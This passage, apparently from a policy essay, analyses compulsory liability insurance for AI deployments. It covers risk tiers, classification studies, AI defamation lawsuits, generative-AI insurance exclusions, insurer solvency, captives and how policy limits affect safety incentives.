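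A firm could also add a human approver. The European Parliament's definition of high risk applied only to systems that operate autonomously, so having a person click "approve" might have taken a system out of the upper tier. If the accountant's agent proposes 2,000 payments a day and one clerk approves them during an eight-hour shift, the clerk has about 14 seconds for each payment, which is hardly enough time to check an invoice.

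Real supervision reduces risk, so the law should take it into account. If a clerk must approve each invoice that an AI agent handles, a tester could slip false invoices into the queue and count how many the clerk stops. If the clerk approves nearly all the false invoices, the regulator should treat the agent as unsupervised.

A business could avoid a threshold based on possible loss by dividing its work among small companies. If the accountant's agent can reach $50 million of clients' money and the law requires insurance above $1 million, the accountant could set up 60 companies, each with access to about $830,000. No company would cross the threshold, but one faulty update could still misdirect the whole $50 million. The law could prevent this by adding up the possible losses of companies under common ownership. Sixty unrelated accountants who rent the same agent would be harder to deal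 with, because each can cause only its own share of the loss.

For similar reasons, a mandate should not exempt small firms just because they are small. The 2026 amendments to the AI Act, published on EUR-Lex, extended a simpler way of meeting its quality management rules to all small and medium-sized firms. Such relief may be reasonable for paperwork, but an exemption from insurance would excuse the firms least able to compensate the people they harm.

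General-purpose agents are hard to sort into tiers even when nobody is trying to cheat, because their uses change from task to task. An AI office assistant might write an advertisement, rank job applicants and pay a supplier in the same morning. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, a guide from a company that sells compliance software, explains that a business takes on the duties of a provider if it uses a general-purpose system for one of the AI Act's listed high-risk purposes. That rule identifies a responsible firm, but the firm may not notice when an employee's new request puts the system to a high-risk use.

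Agents may be easier to classify by what they have permission to do. An agent without access to the business's bank account cannot ordinarily pay anyone, and an auditor can check its permissions without reading every request. The business would then insure against the most dangerous action it allows the agent to take, even if the agent seldom takes it, though the insurer could charge less for rare use.

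But this method would miss the gas explosion. That agent needed permission only to sort messages and send repair crews, and the harm came from what it failed to do. A workable test has to cover both what the agent can do and what people rely on it to notice.

### How often do classifiers struggle?

Early evidence suggests that even people with some expertise find AI uses hard to sort. appliedAI's *AI Act* (2023), a study by a German initiative that helps companies adopt AI, classified more than 100 business systems under drafts of the Act. It classed 18 per cent as high-risk and 42 per cent as low-risk, while the other 40 per cent were unclear. The high-risk share could therefore have been anywhere from 18 to 58 per cent. The unclear cases involved critical infrastructure, employment and law enforcement.

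The final Act differs from those drafts. According to the appliedAI Institute for Europe's *Risk Classification Database*, the 2023 work did not consider the exemption for systems that pose no significant risk, and the sample came mainly from industry.

In its later study, the appliedAI Institute for Europe used a language model and human reviewers to classify 2,451 uses of AI by 628 German start-ups under the final Act. It could not classify 69 of the start-ups, or 11 per cent. It classified 25.4 per cent of the other 559 as high-risk, and concluded that this was far above the 5 to 15 per cent the Commission had expected.

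The comparison is misleading because the Commission estimated a share of AI applications, whereas the Institute counted a whole start-up as high-risk if any of its uses was. If each of the 142 high-risk start-ups had only one such use, about 6 per cent of the 2,451 uses would be high-risk, which is within the Commission's range. Applying the exemption for systems without significant risk, which the Institute left out, would lower the figure further.

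The study is more useful for its examples of how context changes the tier. Software that predicts when machines need maintenance may be low-risk in a factory but high-risk in a wind turbine. A tool that plans shifts from expected customer numbers may be low-risk but can become high-risk if it uses individual employees' characteristics. The appliedAI Institute for Europe classified the products from public descriptions, which often lacked such details.

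Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2026), in *Self-Service or Not?*, tested whether people who work with AI systems could classify them. They built an online questionnaire that led users through the Act's rules and gave it to 78 employees of a company with more than 100,000 staff. They watched 11 employees use it and left the other 67 to work alone. Among those working alone, 21 reported difficulty with particular questions, and nine singled out the question about whether other EU product laws called for an outside assessment. Answering it requires knowing up to 20 laws. Of the 11 they watched, only half of those who answered felt confident using the tool without help.

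Schnitzer and colleagues measured difficulty but could not determine how many users reached the legally correct answer. Their participants worked for one large company and had explanations and examples to help them, so a small business working from the Act alone would probably find the task harder.

Several participants who were asked about prohibited uses considered how somebody might misuse the system, although the question concerned its intended use. That was a mistake under the Act, but misuse matters for insurance because an insurer may have to pay when a careless employee uses a system for something its maker never intended.

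Classifying deployments by possible loss would avoid some of the Act's difficult legal questions but would require an estimate in dollars. One competent engineer might estimate the worst loss from a triage error at $5 million and another at $20 million, but they would agree much more easily that it exceeds $1 million.

### Two tiers or a sliding scale?

With only two tiers, a small difference in the estimate of possible harm can decide whether a firm needs any insurance. Suppose the law requires $2 million of cover for any use that could do at least $1 million of harm to outsiders, and insurers charge a yearly premium of 1 per cent of the cover. A firm whose AI use could plausibly do up to $1.1 million of harm must pay $20,000 a year. If it persuades the regulator that the figure is $900,000, it pays nothing.

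A two-tier system also treats very different dangers alike. A firm that could do $100 million of harm would need the same $2 million of cover. The European Parliament's draft had this flaw because it set the same caps for every listed system.

A sliding scale could set the required cover at the worst plausible loss minus the assets the firm can show are available to victims. If the firm with a $1.1 million risk has $300,000 of its own, it needs $800,000 of cover and pays $8,000 for it. Understating the risk by $200,000 now saves it only $2,000. The firm with a $100 million risk and $5 million in assets would need $95 million of cover.

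But a sliding scale only weakens the incentive to understate risk at the threshold, and it creates that incentive everywhere else. If the firm with the $100 million risk lowered its estimate to $60 million, it would save $400,000 a year. The scale also requires a risk estimate for every firm, including a copywriter whose risk is too small to justify an assessment.

A practical compromise would exempt small risks and put the rest into a few broad bands, with upper limits of perhaps $5 million, $25 million and $100 million. Assessors would then have to agree only on the band. Firms would still be tempted to understate their risks to fall into a lower band, so assessors should concentrate inspections on firms just below a boundary.

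### Who should classify, and how often?

The operator knows most about how it uses a system but saves money if the system goes into a low tier. The AI Act leaves much of the decision to providers and relies on records, registration and the chance of an inspection to discourage them from misclassifying their systems. This may work for a company with a reputation and assets to lose, but less well for one with too few assets to pay a court judgment.

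Insurers and testing companies gain customers when more uses need cover, so they should not decide who must buy it. Once a firm has to buy cover, competing insurers may be tempted to win its business by accepting a low estimate of the risk. A company such as AIUC could supply useful test results, but a public authority should set the boundaries between tiers.

Under the European Parliament's draft, the Commission would have reviewed the list of high-risk uses at least every six months, with advice from a committee of national experts, businesses, researchers and representatives of victims. Changes would have come into force six months after the Commission adopted them, so a dangerous new use that appeared just after a review could have gone without compulsory insurance for about a year. If the use belonged to a sector not yet on the list, the wait might have been longer, because the Commission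 was to change the sectors only once every twelve months.

A European Parliament resolution proposed that the Commission classify a system while regulators were assessing the product's safety, so that the need for insurance would be settled before anyone could sell it. That would suit medical devices, but most office agents never go through such an assessment. The resolution also proposed that operators of unlisted systems that repeatedly caused serious harm should be strictly liable, and that if a system was listed later, the listing should apply from the first serious incident. Backdating liability gives victims a better claim, but an operator who had not bought insurance would still be uninsured for those incidents. For these cases, the resolution suggested that governments might set up special compensation funds.

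Reviewing a deployment when it changes matters more than reviewing it on a fixed timetable. A business could declare its agents' permissions and tasks at each annual policy renewal, and report sooner if it gives an agent access to money or machinery, replaces the model or starts relying on it in emergencies. The AI Act's transitional rules are a poor precedent. Under the text on EUR-Lex, a type of system on the market before the new deadlines can generally stay there without meeting the high-risk duties until its design changes significantly. The airline's agent could move to a gas emergency line without a change in its design, and people living nearby would need the protection from the day it took its first call.

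## What happens to low-risk uses left without cover?

A business that libels a competitor in an AI-written advertisement owes the same damages whether or not the law requires it to carry insurance. If the law doesn't require insurance, the business must pay from its own assets or from a policy it chose to buy.

### Why exempt them?

The copywriting firm can easily pay a $200,000 libel claim, and its expected loss is $400 a year if an editor checks its work. If an insurer spends $1,500 a year selling the firm a policy, reading its application and keeping its records, the firm would pay at least $1,900, nearly four-fifths of it for administration. If 100,000 such firms had to insure, they would spend $150 million a year on administration to cover $40 million of expected harm. For the chemical firm with its shut-off system, even a $30,000 inspection would be small compared with the $200,000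 of harm expected each year.

The same costs would prevent compulsory cover from doing much for safety. Employing an editor changes the copywriting firm's expected loss by only $1,600 a year, so an insurer would lose money by spending $2,000 to check whether it has one. The insurer could ask on a form, but the firm could tick the box either way, so the premium would probably be the same with or without an editor. Michigan's tank insurers priced fairly small losses well, but the expected clean-up bill there was about $8,000 a year per facility, and a tank's age is much easier to verify than an editor's diligence.

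### How marketing copy can lead to a lawsuit

Suppose a solar company asks an AI model for an ad comparing the company with local rivals, and the model falsely writes that one rival is under investigation for fraud. If the claim damages the rival's reputation, the rival can sue for defamation. In the United States, an ordinary business generally has to show that the publisher was at least careless, which shouldn't be hard if nobody checked the accusation.

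Subtler errors can also be defamatory. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Two New Large Libel Models Lawsuits* (2026) describes a man who settled a case with American financial regulators without any court finding that he had committed fraud. He is suing Google and X because their AI systems allegedly reported such a finding. A model that condenses a true news story into a punchy advertising line could make the same mistake.

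Copyright claims arise when the output reproduces somebody else's words or pictures. AI Central's *The coverage gap* repeats an example from the insurer HSB, in which an AI-produced marketing brochure contains copyrighted material. Under American law, the business that prints the brochure can be liable even if it did not know about the copying. A court can award up to $30,000 for each work, or up to $150,000 if the infringement was deliberate. Lawsuits over how developers build their models, such as the copyright case that Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion, are a separate risk.

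An advertisement can also be unlawful because it is misleading, even if it doesn't defame anyone or copy anything. If an AI-generated advertisement includes a made-up test result or a promise that solar panels will eliminate electricity bills, competitors may sue over lost sales, and a consumer protection agency may take action.

An editor can easily notice an accusation against a named rival and look it up, but a copied passage is harder to spot because nothing in the text shows where it came from. Nobody has a good count of how often AI-written advertisements lead to legal claims of either kind. By mid-June 2026, The Volokh Conspiracy had counted nine American lawsuits over allegedly defamatory AI output. That is very few for such a widely used technology, but the count leaves out disputes that businesses settle before anyone sues.

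### Air Canada and Wolf River

Two of the best-known disputes over harmful AI text concern a customer-service chatbot and a search engine. They help show how large a claim over a few false sentences can be, though neither involved marketing copy.

Jake Moffatt booked a flight with Air Canada after his grandmother's death. The airline's chatbot suggested that he could apply for a reduced bereavement fare afterwards, which the airline did not allow. In the small-claims case *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. It awarded Moffatt C$650.88 for negligent misrepresentation, according to CTV News' *Air Canada's chatbot gave a B.C. man the wrong information*. With interest and fees, the total came to C$812.02.

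The tribunal thought it unreasonable to expect customers to check one part of a website against another. The law firm Lerners notes that Air Canada made no effort to explain how the chatbot worked or why it was wrong. The case is an example of a loss that needs no compulsory insurance, because the victim was a customer, the sum was tiny and the airline could easily pay it.

Wolf River Electric, a solar installer in Minnesota, is the kind of outsider that matters for an insurance mandate. Its complaint, *LTL LED, LLC v. Google LLC* (2025), alleges that Google's AI Overview, the summary above the search results, showed people a claim that the state's attorney general was suing the company for deceptive sales practices. The summary cited four web pages, including the attorney general's announcement, which named ten parties to a lawsuit, none of them Wolf River.

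The company put its losses for 2024 at $24.7 million and later estimated its total damages at $110 million to $210 million. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026) quotes the company's account of one customer who cancelled a $150,000 contract after reading the false claims. On 9 January 2026 a federal judge sent the case back to Minnesota's state courts because Google had asked too late to move it to federal court. The ruling did not decide whether Google had defamed anyone or how much any damages should be.

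Other courts have begun to take such claims seriously. In July 2026 a Delaware Superior Court judge refused to dismiss another AI defamation claim, in *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026), so the case can continue but remains undecided. A Munich court went further and held Google responsible for false statements in an AI Overview, though the journalist Connor reported that the ruling was not final and that Google would appeal.

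If Wolf River's figures are roughly right, false text can do far more than $200,000 of harm. Two cancelled contracts of the size it describes would total $300,000. But Google's summary reached people who were searching for the company by name, often just before deciding whether to hire it. A small firm's advertisement usually has a much smaller audience, and a firm that can afford to reach millions of people can usually afford a large claim too, though a social media post can spread widely for free. The case for exempting copy that names competitors is therefore weaker than the case for exempting copy that only describes the seller's own products.

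### Cover that a business may already have

A business without an AI policy may still have cover under its other policies. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, says people generally agree that ordinary business policies cover AI, because insurers wrote most of them before generative AI was in wide use. Jones Day's *AEye on Coverage* (2026) lists several kinds of policy that might cover an AI loss, including general liability, cyber and professional policies for technology firms.

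A bakery that writes its own advertisements with AI would probably get the most useful cover from its general liability policy. The standard American form has a section for "personal and advertising injury", which covers libel, disparagement of a rival's goods and copyright infringement in an advertisement. The section usually excludes complaints that the bakery's goods are worse than advertised, so it doesn't cover many false advertising claims. It also excludes most claims against firms whose business is advertising or publishing, so a copywriting agency normally needs a professional or media policy to cover libel.

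Haynes Boone's *What Every Lawyer Should Know* explains that an insurer has a broad duty to defend its customer, and that defence costs under a general liability policy typically do not count towards the policy limit. For a small business, having its defence paid for can be worth more than having the compensation paid. For example, a competitor might demand $15,000 over a disputed slogan when fighting the claim would cost $60,000.

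### What the new exclusions remove

Since January 2026, insurers have been able to add any of three standard exclusions for generative AI to a policy. Each is an endorsement, a page attached to a policy that changes its terms. The Insurance Services Office (ISO), a unit of the data company Verisk that writes the policy forms most American insurers use, drafted all three, and PropertyCasualty360's *General Liability Endorsements* (2025) reproduces the wording.

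| Form | Policy it changes | Harm it excludes if it arises from generative AI | Effect on advertising injury |
|---|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | General liability | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury | Removes the cover |
| CG 40 48 | General liability | Personal and advertising injury only | Removes the cover |
| CG 35 08 | Products and completed work | Bodily injury and property damage | None, because this policy does not cover advertising injury |

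With CG 40 48 attached, the bakery would lose its cover for an AI-written libel, but the apartment company would keep its cover for the gas explosion, provided nothing else in the policy excluded it. An insurer that chose this form would stop covering the use that Dattani considered harmless while continuing to cover one that can kill people. It could have reason to do this, because Dattani was asking which harms outsiders need protection from, whereas an insurer also has to consider which claims it expects to receive and can price.

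All three forms define generative AI as a machine-learning system trained on data "with the ability to create content or responses" (Insurance Services Office, *Exclusion*, 2025). That plainly includes a chatbot that drafts advertisements. It is less clear whether the exclusions apply when a person writes an advertisement and a chatbot only shortens it. They cover harm "arising out of" generative AI. American courts often read that phrase broadly, so an insurer might argue that any contribution from the chatbot is enough. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who handles insurance disputes, said in Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) that no leading case yet shows how courts will interpret the exclusions.

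The copywriting agency could face a different exclusion. In 2025 the insurer Berkley introduced an "absolute" AI exclusion for several kinds of policy, including professional liability. According to Insurance Journal, it applies to creating or distributing content using AI, and to failing to notice that someone else's content came from AI. An agency whose policy includes this exclusion might have no cover for much of its daily work.

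Insurers can choose whether to use any of these clauses, and in July 2026 Verisk did not know how many were adopting its forms. Where insurers adopt the clauses, exempting low-risk uses from a mandate will leave more firms uninsured than a legislator might expect from 2025 policies.

### Objections to the exemption

An exemption based on use would also apply to a freelance copywriter with only $20,000 in savings. If a victim had a $200,000 claim against the copywriter, $180,000 of it could go unpaid. The copywriter also wouldn't pay $1,000 a year for an editor who would reduce the copywriter's own expected loss by only $160.

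This gap is real, but a mandate would be an expensive way to fill it. At the earlier odds of 1 per cent without an editor, the expected shortfall is $1,800 a year, and an insurer might spend $1,500 on administration to cover it. The freelancer still wouldn't hire the editor if the premium were flat. The victim may also be able to sue the client that published the advertisement, and the client may have more money. The law does not generally make copywriters insure against libels they write themselves. To justify a special duty for AI-written copy, a legislator would need evidence that it is considerably more dangerous than human-written copy, and nobody has yet produced that evidence.

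Small harms can also add up. If Air Canada's chatbot had misled 10,000 passengers in the same way, at C$650.88 each, the airline would have owed about C$6.5 million. It could have paid, but most passengers would probably not have gone to a tribunal over C$650.88. A consumer protection agency that could order refunds for everyone would help them more than compulsory insurance would.

The danger is greater when thousands of small businesses rent the same tool. Suppose 50,000 of them publish the same photograph because their marketing software reproduced it, and each owes the photographer $2,000, for a total of $100 million. If all 50,000 had to buy insurance, their policies might all face claims at once. It would be simpler to make the software company show that it could pay for a fault in its product, and to exempt its customers.

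An AI tool that was exempt because its use was harmless might also stay exempt after that use changes. A shop that bought a tool to write product descriptions may start using it for installation instructions. In another of HSB's examples, a chatbot's faulty guide to installing an appliance causes water damage. The shop could also use its tool to write dosage advice for a food supplement, where a mistake could injure somebody.

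If the law exempts the use rather than the tool, the exemption ends at that point, but the shop may not notice. The only insurance that might then compensate the victim is the shop's ordinary liability policy. CG 40 48 would leave that policy's cover for the water damage in place, but the broader exclusion, CG 40 47, would remove it. CG 40 47 therefore removes more cover from the exempt tier, although both exclusions remove the libel cover that a marketing business is more likely to need.

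### Lighter measures

Dattani's answer for low-risk uses was independent testing. A tester could ask a marketing tool to write about hundreds of real companies and count how often it invents a lawsuit or copies a protected text. The copywriting firm could never justify paying AIUC's fees for this testing on its own. But if the tool's seller pays $50,000 and has 5,000 customers, the cost is $10 per customer. Testing the tool once for everyone is also the best way to find a fault that all its users share.

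CSIS proposes that governments license independent organisations to verify AI systems, which might ease the worry that testers will be lenient with the companies that pay them. In *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*, the technology policy researcher Riedenstein (2025) expects cautious insurers to reward companies that use AI responsibly, but a copywriter whose expected loss is $400 a year could not save much from any discount on the premium. Testing the tool also cannot establish whether an advertisement later written with it is true, so somebody still has to read each one.

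Disclosure is cheaper, but its value depends on who is told. Labeling an advertisement as written by AI does little for a competitor libeled in it, because customers may believe the advertisement anyway. In the Munich case, Google argued that users knew not to trust AI-generated information blindly, but the court rejected this. A published address for complaints, with a duty to answer quickly, would probably help more. Wolf River's employees found the false summary in September 2024, and according to the company's complaint, the statement was still online when it sued the following March. Prompt correction would not have prevented the harm, but it could have greatly reduced it.

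Businesses also need to know what their own policies exclude. AI Central warns that many will find an AI exclusion only in the fine print of a renewed policy. The lawyers Gray and Mills point out that a company whose policy does not mention AI may learn only after an accident that the insurer will not pay. Requiring insurers to state on the first page whether they cover harm from AI would cost very little and would let a business decide whether to buy more cover, change insurers or stop using the tool.

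A business that wants more cover can buy an AI policy or a rider that expressly adds AI to its existing policy. Gray and Mills note that either may come with audits or limits on automated decisions. In March 2026, HSB launched a policy for small and medium-sized businesses that covers advertising injury from AI-produced content as well as bodily injury and property damage. An owner who would rather pay a steady premium than risk a $200,000 claim can reasonably buy such a policy, even if most of the premium goes to administration.

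Clients may require cover by contract even where the law leaves it optional. Gallagher's *What construction companies should know*, a broker's alert, warns builders that an AI exclusion in their insurance can put them in breach of contract or lose them a bid. Marketing agencies with large clients could face the same demands. Unless a client requires it, the freelancer with $20,000 in savings is the least likely to buy cover, since the premium would mostly go towards protecting other people.

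## What counts as a strong balance sheet, and how much cover is enough?

Dattani wanted an insurer with a strong balance sheet to cover the dangerous uses of AI. A balance sheet lists what a company owns and what it owes, and an insurer's is strong if it could still pay every valid claim after an unusually bad year. A mandate needs a test of that strength as well as a minimum amount of cover, because an insurer with only $10 million can't pay a $100 million claim in full.

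### Reserves, capital and reinsurance

An insurer needs much of its money for accidents that have already happened. For example, an insurer with $1 billion in bonds and other assets might expect to pay $700 million on past accidents, including some that nobody has reported yet. It holds that sum as reserves. The remaining $300 million is its capital, which absorbs losses that turn out worse than expected. If the insurer has underestimated past claims by $200 million, its true capital is only $100 million. Liability insurers can easily make this mistake, because injured people may sue years after an accident.

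Regulators set a minimum amount of capital for insurers. The European Union's rules (Solvency II) aim to ensure that an insurer has enough to survive all but the worst year in 200. In the United States, the minimum depends on how risky the insurer's investments and policies are. Trout notes that regulators intervene more as an insurer's capital falls, and take control of the insurer as a last resort.

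How much capital an insurer needs depends heavily on how diversified its risks are. The insurer of the thousand property managers, who each pay $25,000 for $2 million of cover, collects $25 million a year and expects ten claims of $1.4 million each. If the accidents are independent, a one-in-200 year would produce around 19 claims, costing $26.6 million. If $6 million of the premiums goes on expenses, the insurer needs $7.6 million of capital to pay them all. But if all the managers use the same agent and one faulty update causes 300 claims, the insurer owes $420 million and needs about $400 million of capital. An insurer that also covers ships, houses and crops can use the same capital to back all its policies, because they are unlikely to produce large losses in the same year.

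Reinsurance spreads the risk further. An insurer that sells a $50 million policy might keep $10 million of the risk and pay reinsurers to take the other $40 million. If a reinsurer fails, the insurer still owes its customer the whole $50 million, so its ability to pay may depend on its reinsurers' finances as well as its own.

Few customers can check all this for themselves, so they rely on financial strength ratings. AM Best, an agency that specialises in insurers, examines a company's capital, reserves, reinsurance and profits and gives it a letter grade. The top grades are A++ and A+, followed by A and A-. Trout suggests that a mandate could accept only insurers with a minimum rating, for example A or better from AM Best. Such a rating is an opinion about whether the insurer will be able to pay, not whether a particular policy covers an accident. Insurers also pay AM Best to rate them,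 which creates the same conflict of interest that Labenz raised about bond-rating agencies.

An insurer's rating matters more for AI cover than for an ordinary policy. Trout expects major insurers to offer the first cover through "excess and surplus lines", the part of the American market that takes risks other insurers decline. Regulators have less control over prices and policy wording there. If an insurer in that market fails, its customers generally cannot turn to the state funds that pay some of the claims against other failed insurers.

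### Whose money is behind an AIUC policy?

AIUC has raised $40 million, too little to pay one $50 million claim, so the strength of its cover depends on the insurers behind it. Kvist told the technology news site VentureBeat that "the balance sheets of the big insurers" would back the policies.

When ElevenLabs announced its policy in February 2026, it described the companies behind AIUC's cover only as "leading insurers". Lovable, whose AI agents write software, earned AIUC's certificate that August. Stan (2026), in *Lovable gets AI agent certification backed by Lloyd's insurance*, reported that customers who use a certified agent have cover through Lloyd's of London. Stan also wrote that AIUC underwrites the risk, but in insurance, underwriting can mean choosing customers and setting prices without bearing the losses.

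Lloyd's is a market, not a single insurer. Its members put up capital in groups called syndicates, and each member owes only its own share of a claim. If a member cannot pay, Lloyd's can draw on a central fund that all members support. AM Best rates the market as a whole, so a small syndicate can offer customers the same rating as a large one. Syndicates can authorise outside firms, called coverholders, to sell policies for them. Armilla AI, AIUC's Canadian competitor, became a coverholder in 2024.

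If AIUC closed, the insurers behind it would still owe the claims on policies it had sold. But if three insurers had each taken a third of a policy and one failed, the other two would normally owe only their own thirds. A mandate could therefore require the insurance certificate to list every insurer with its share and rating, so that a regulator could check them without relying on the agent that sold the policy.

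### When the insurer cannot pay

An insurer can be judgment-proof, just as its customer can. Suppose a small insurer with $10 million of capital offers our chemical firm $100 million of cover. The firm has no shut-off system, so it has a 1 per cent chance each year of doing $100 million of harm, and the premium should be at least $1 million. But the insurer's owners can lose only $10 million, so their expected loss is $100,000 a year. They could charge $200,000 and still expect a profit.

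A strong insurer cannot match that price, so the firm buys the cheap policy and complies with the mandate. After an accident, though, the town can collect only about $15 million, including the firm's own $5 million. The policy also does little for safety, because the shut-off system costs $300,000 and would save the firm and its insurer a combined $120,000 a year.

A rating requirement would keep out this insurer, because AM Best compares an insurer's capital with the losses it might have to pay. Trout warns that without such a requirement, competition could become a race to the bottom. Insurers entering a new market may deliberately underprice cover to win customers and gather data on losses before their rivals do. He does not expect weak insurers to add much to this problem, since they may avoid a novel risk while they try to repair their ratings. The temptation to underprice is probably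 stronger where victims sue many years later. Trout cites a suggestion that underwriters may charge too little for such cover because their successors will have to deal with the claims.

Even so, a rating is a weak check on the price of any one product, because it applies to the whole company. An insurer with $10 billion of capital could sell our firm $50 million of cover at a tenth of the proper price and put only 0.5 per cent of its capital at risk, so its rating would hardly suffer. The town would collect up to the policy limit, but the firm would have little financial reason to prevent the accident.

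Regulators could also watch the loss ratio, the share of premiums that goes on claims. Trout says that insurers usually aim for 40 to 60 per cent, and that a ratio above 90 per cent suggests underpricing or unexpectedly high claims. But for an accident that happens once a century, the ratio would be zero in almost every year, even if the policy was underpriced.

### Should a rich company insure itself?

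A hospital group with $500 million in assets can pay a $10 million claim over its triage software without insurance. If insurers pay out 60 per cent of their premiums in claims, a company with expected losses of $1 million a year would pay about $1.67 million in premiums. By insuring itself, it could save much of the extra $670,000, and its victims would still get their money.

Large companies often do this through a captive, and Trout notes that many use one to satisfy existing mandates, such as the duty to insure against injuries to workers. A captive files fewer forms and prices with regulators, avoids an outside insurer's mark-up and can buy reinsurance directly. It also lets the company share less information with outsiders, but that removes one of the main safety benefits of insurance.

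Kvist said in The Cognitive Revolution interview that AI developers sometimes self-insure by guaranteeing their products with their own money. He called this "a great way to do it" but added that their balance sheets might not be able to cover the loss.

Trout's objection to captives would apply even if every victim got paid, because he also wants premiums to restrain overconfident or hurried developers. An outside insurer that thinks a developer has rushed its safety tests can charge it another $20 million, but if a captive charges the same amount, the money stays within the developer's corporate group. A founder who thinks a disaster is impossible can also staff the captive with managers who agree.

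A poor rating would also do little to restrain a captive. An ordinary insurer that takes on too much risk may lose its rating and then its customers, but a captive's only customer is its owner, who can ignore the downgrade. Solvency rules still apply to captives, but they set only a minimum. Trout adds that if the largest developers insured themselves, smaller ones would struggle to find cover, which would weaken competition.

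These are good reasons not to let a few leading developers assess their own catastrophic risks. They are much weaker for the hospital group, which is not racing to release a new model and has long experience of malpractice claims. A law could let a company insure itself when the worst plausible loss is a small part of its assets and an independent tester has examined the system. The $10 million triage claim is 2 per cent of the hospital group's assets, so the group would easily meet the first condition.

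The money must also be available when victims need it. A captive that has lent its funds back to its parent holds little more than the parent's promise to repay, and if the accident ruins the parent, the captive will probably fail too. The law should therefore count only assets that the company has set aside where its other creditors cannot take them. The case for allowing a captive is stronger if it passes most of the risk to reinsurers, because the reinsurers have their own reason to inspect the system.

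Companies too small to insure themselves could share their risks. Afroze, of the Center for AI & Digital Policy, draws on the mutual clubs that shipowners set up in 1855 for ideas about insuring AI agents. A mutual offers some of the savings of a captive insurer without leaving each company to judge its own risks.

### Choosing the policy limit

Even the strongest insurer will do little for safety if the policy limit is too low. Suppose the law requires our chemical firm to buy $25 million of cover. An accident would then cost the insurer $25 million and the firm its own $5 million, for a total of $30 million. The shut-off system cuts the yearly chance of an accident by 0.8 percentage points, which reduces their combined expected loss by $240,000. The firm would save $200,000 of this through a lower premium and $40,000 through lower expected liability. The system costs $300,000, so it is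 still not worth buying.

For the system to be worthwhile, the firm and its insurer must together have more than $37.5 million at stake. The firm supplies $5 million, so the policy limit must exceed $32.5 million.

| Policy limit | Yearly saving from the shut-off system | Harm left unpaid after an accident |
|---|---|---|
| No insurance | $40,000 | $95 million |
| $25 million | $240,000 | $70 million |
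| $32.5 million | $300,000 | $62.5 million |
| $50 million | $440,000 | $45 million |
| $95 million | $800,000 | None |

A limit slightly above $32.5 million would lead the firm to install the system, but victims of an accident could still lose more than $60 million. The limit would also be too low to make the firm buy a more expensive system that cut the risk by the same amount for $700,000 a year. That system would be worth having because it would prevent $800,000 of expected harm, but the firm would buy it only if the limit exceeded $82.5 million.

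Low limits also keep some businesses open that should close. With a $50 million policy, our firm's costs would be $410,000: $300,000 for the shut-off system, $100,000 in premium and $10,000 in expected liability. The cost to society is $500,000. A similar business that earned $450,000 a year would stay open, although it cost society more than it earned.

All these figures assume that the premium equals the insurer's expected claims and falls by the full amount that the precaution saves. AIUC promises better terms for safer systems, but that doesn't show how closely its prices follow the risk. If our firm's insurer passed on only half the saving, the firm would install the system only if the limit exceeded $65 million, and if the insurer passed on none of it, the firm wouldn't install the system at any limit.

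A higher coverage limit may also improve the insurer's inspection. Insurance insiders told Trout that policies above roughly $100 million get a disproportionate share of insurers' attention.

### What the cover might cost

Trout gives typical premiums as a percentage of the policy limit. The last column applies them to a $50 million policy.

| Type of cover | Yearly premium as a share of the limit | Yearly premium for $50 million |
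|---|---|---|
| Typical cyber insurance | 0.05–0.5% | $25,000–$250,000 |
| Technology errors and omissions | 0.3–3% | $150,000–$1.5 million |
| Catastrophic AI risks | About 6–10% | $3 million–$5 million |

Technology errors and omissions insurance covers a firm whose product or service fails a client. The property manager's premium of $25,000 for $2 million of cover is 1.25 per cent of the limit, well within that range. Cyber cover for a very large and complex business occasionally costs about ten times the usual rate. The figures for catastrophic AI risks are less certain, because they come from Trout's conversations with insurers about compulsory cover for leading AI developers, not from policies that developers have bought.

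Our chemical firm could afford the lower rates. With the shut-off system, expected claims on its $50 million policy are $100,000 a year. If claims take up 60 per cent of premiums, the insurer would charge about $167,000, or a third of 1 per cent of the limit. The firm earns $700,000 before any of these costs, so it could pay for both the policy and the system.

At 6 per cent it would owe $3 million and have to close. That premium is 30 times the expected claims, but an insurer that cannot tell a 0.2 per cent risk from a 5 per cent one may well charge it. Trout notes that early prices for a new risk tend to be high because insurers charge for their uncertainty. A mandate introduced too soon could therefore force careful firms to close along with reckless ones.

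### How a $50 million policy can shrink

Our chemical firm could buy $50 million of cover for mistakes by its AI agents and still have none for a toxic cloud. Many American liability policies exclude most pollution, whoever or whatever caused it. An insurer might agree to cover chemical releases, but only up to a sub-limit, a lower maximum for one kind of loss. If the sub-limit were $5 million, the shut-off system would save the firm only $80,000 a year, so the firm would not install it. Trout expects insurers to add exclusions and sub-limits for catastrophes wherever a mandate allows them, so the law should apply its minimum to the accident it is meant to cover, not to the policy as a whole.

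A loss can also go unpaid because it is unclear which of two policies covers it. In IAPP's *How AI liability risks are challenging the insurance landscape*, the lawyer Thomas Bentz asked whether a company's general liability policy or its cyber policy should cover an injury caused by an AI program. In a dispute over the neighbour's injuries from the gas explosion, each insurer could argue that the other should pay. Cover designed for business customers may not help her either. ElevenLabs' example of an insurable loss was an agent that misinforms a customer, which is very different from an explosion that injures a neighbour.

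Whether a policy pays can also depend on when the claim arrives. An occurrence policy covers accidents that happen while it is in force, even if the victim sues ten years later, whereas a claims-made policy covers only claims that arrive while it is in force or during an agreed extension. Suppose the toxic cloud escapes in 2027, the firm closes in 2028 and a resident falls ill in 2030. A claims-made policy that ended in 2028 with no extension would pay her nothing.

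Insurers have good reason to prefer claims-made terms. Trout describes how workers who breathed asbestos in the 1950s and 1960s brought very costly lawsuits decades later, when many of the old occurrence policies still applied. A mandate could allow claims-made policies but require a firm that closes or changes insurer to buy an extension for late claims. If it required occurrence policies, the insurer's financial strength would matter even more, because the insurer would have to be solvent many years later.

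Policies commonly set one limit for all claims in a year. If our firm had to pay $30 million for an accident in March, only $20 million of its $50 million limit would remain for another in October. Legal costs reduce this further if the policy counts them towards the limit. A regulator could make the firm restore its cover after a large claim or stop work until it had done so.

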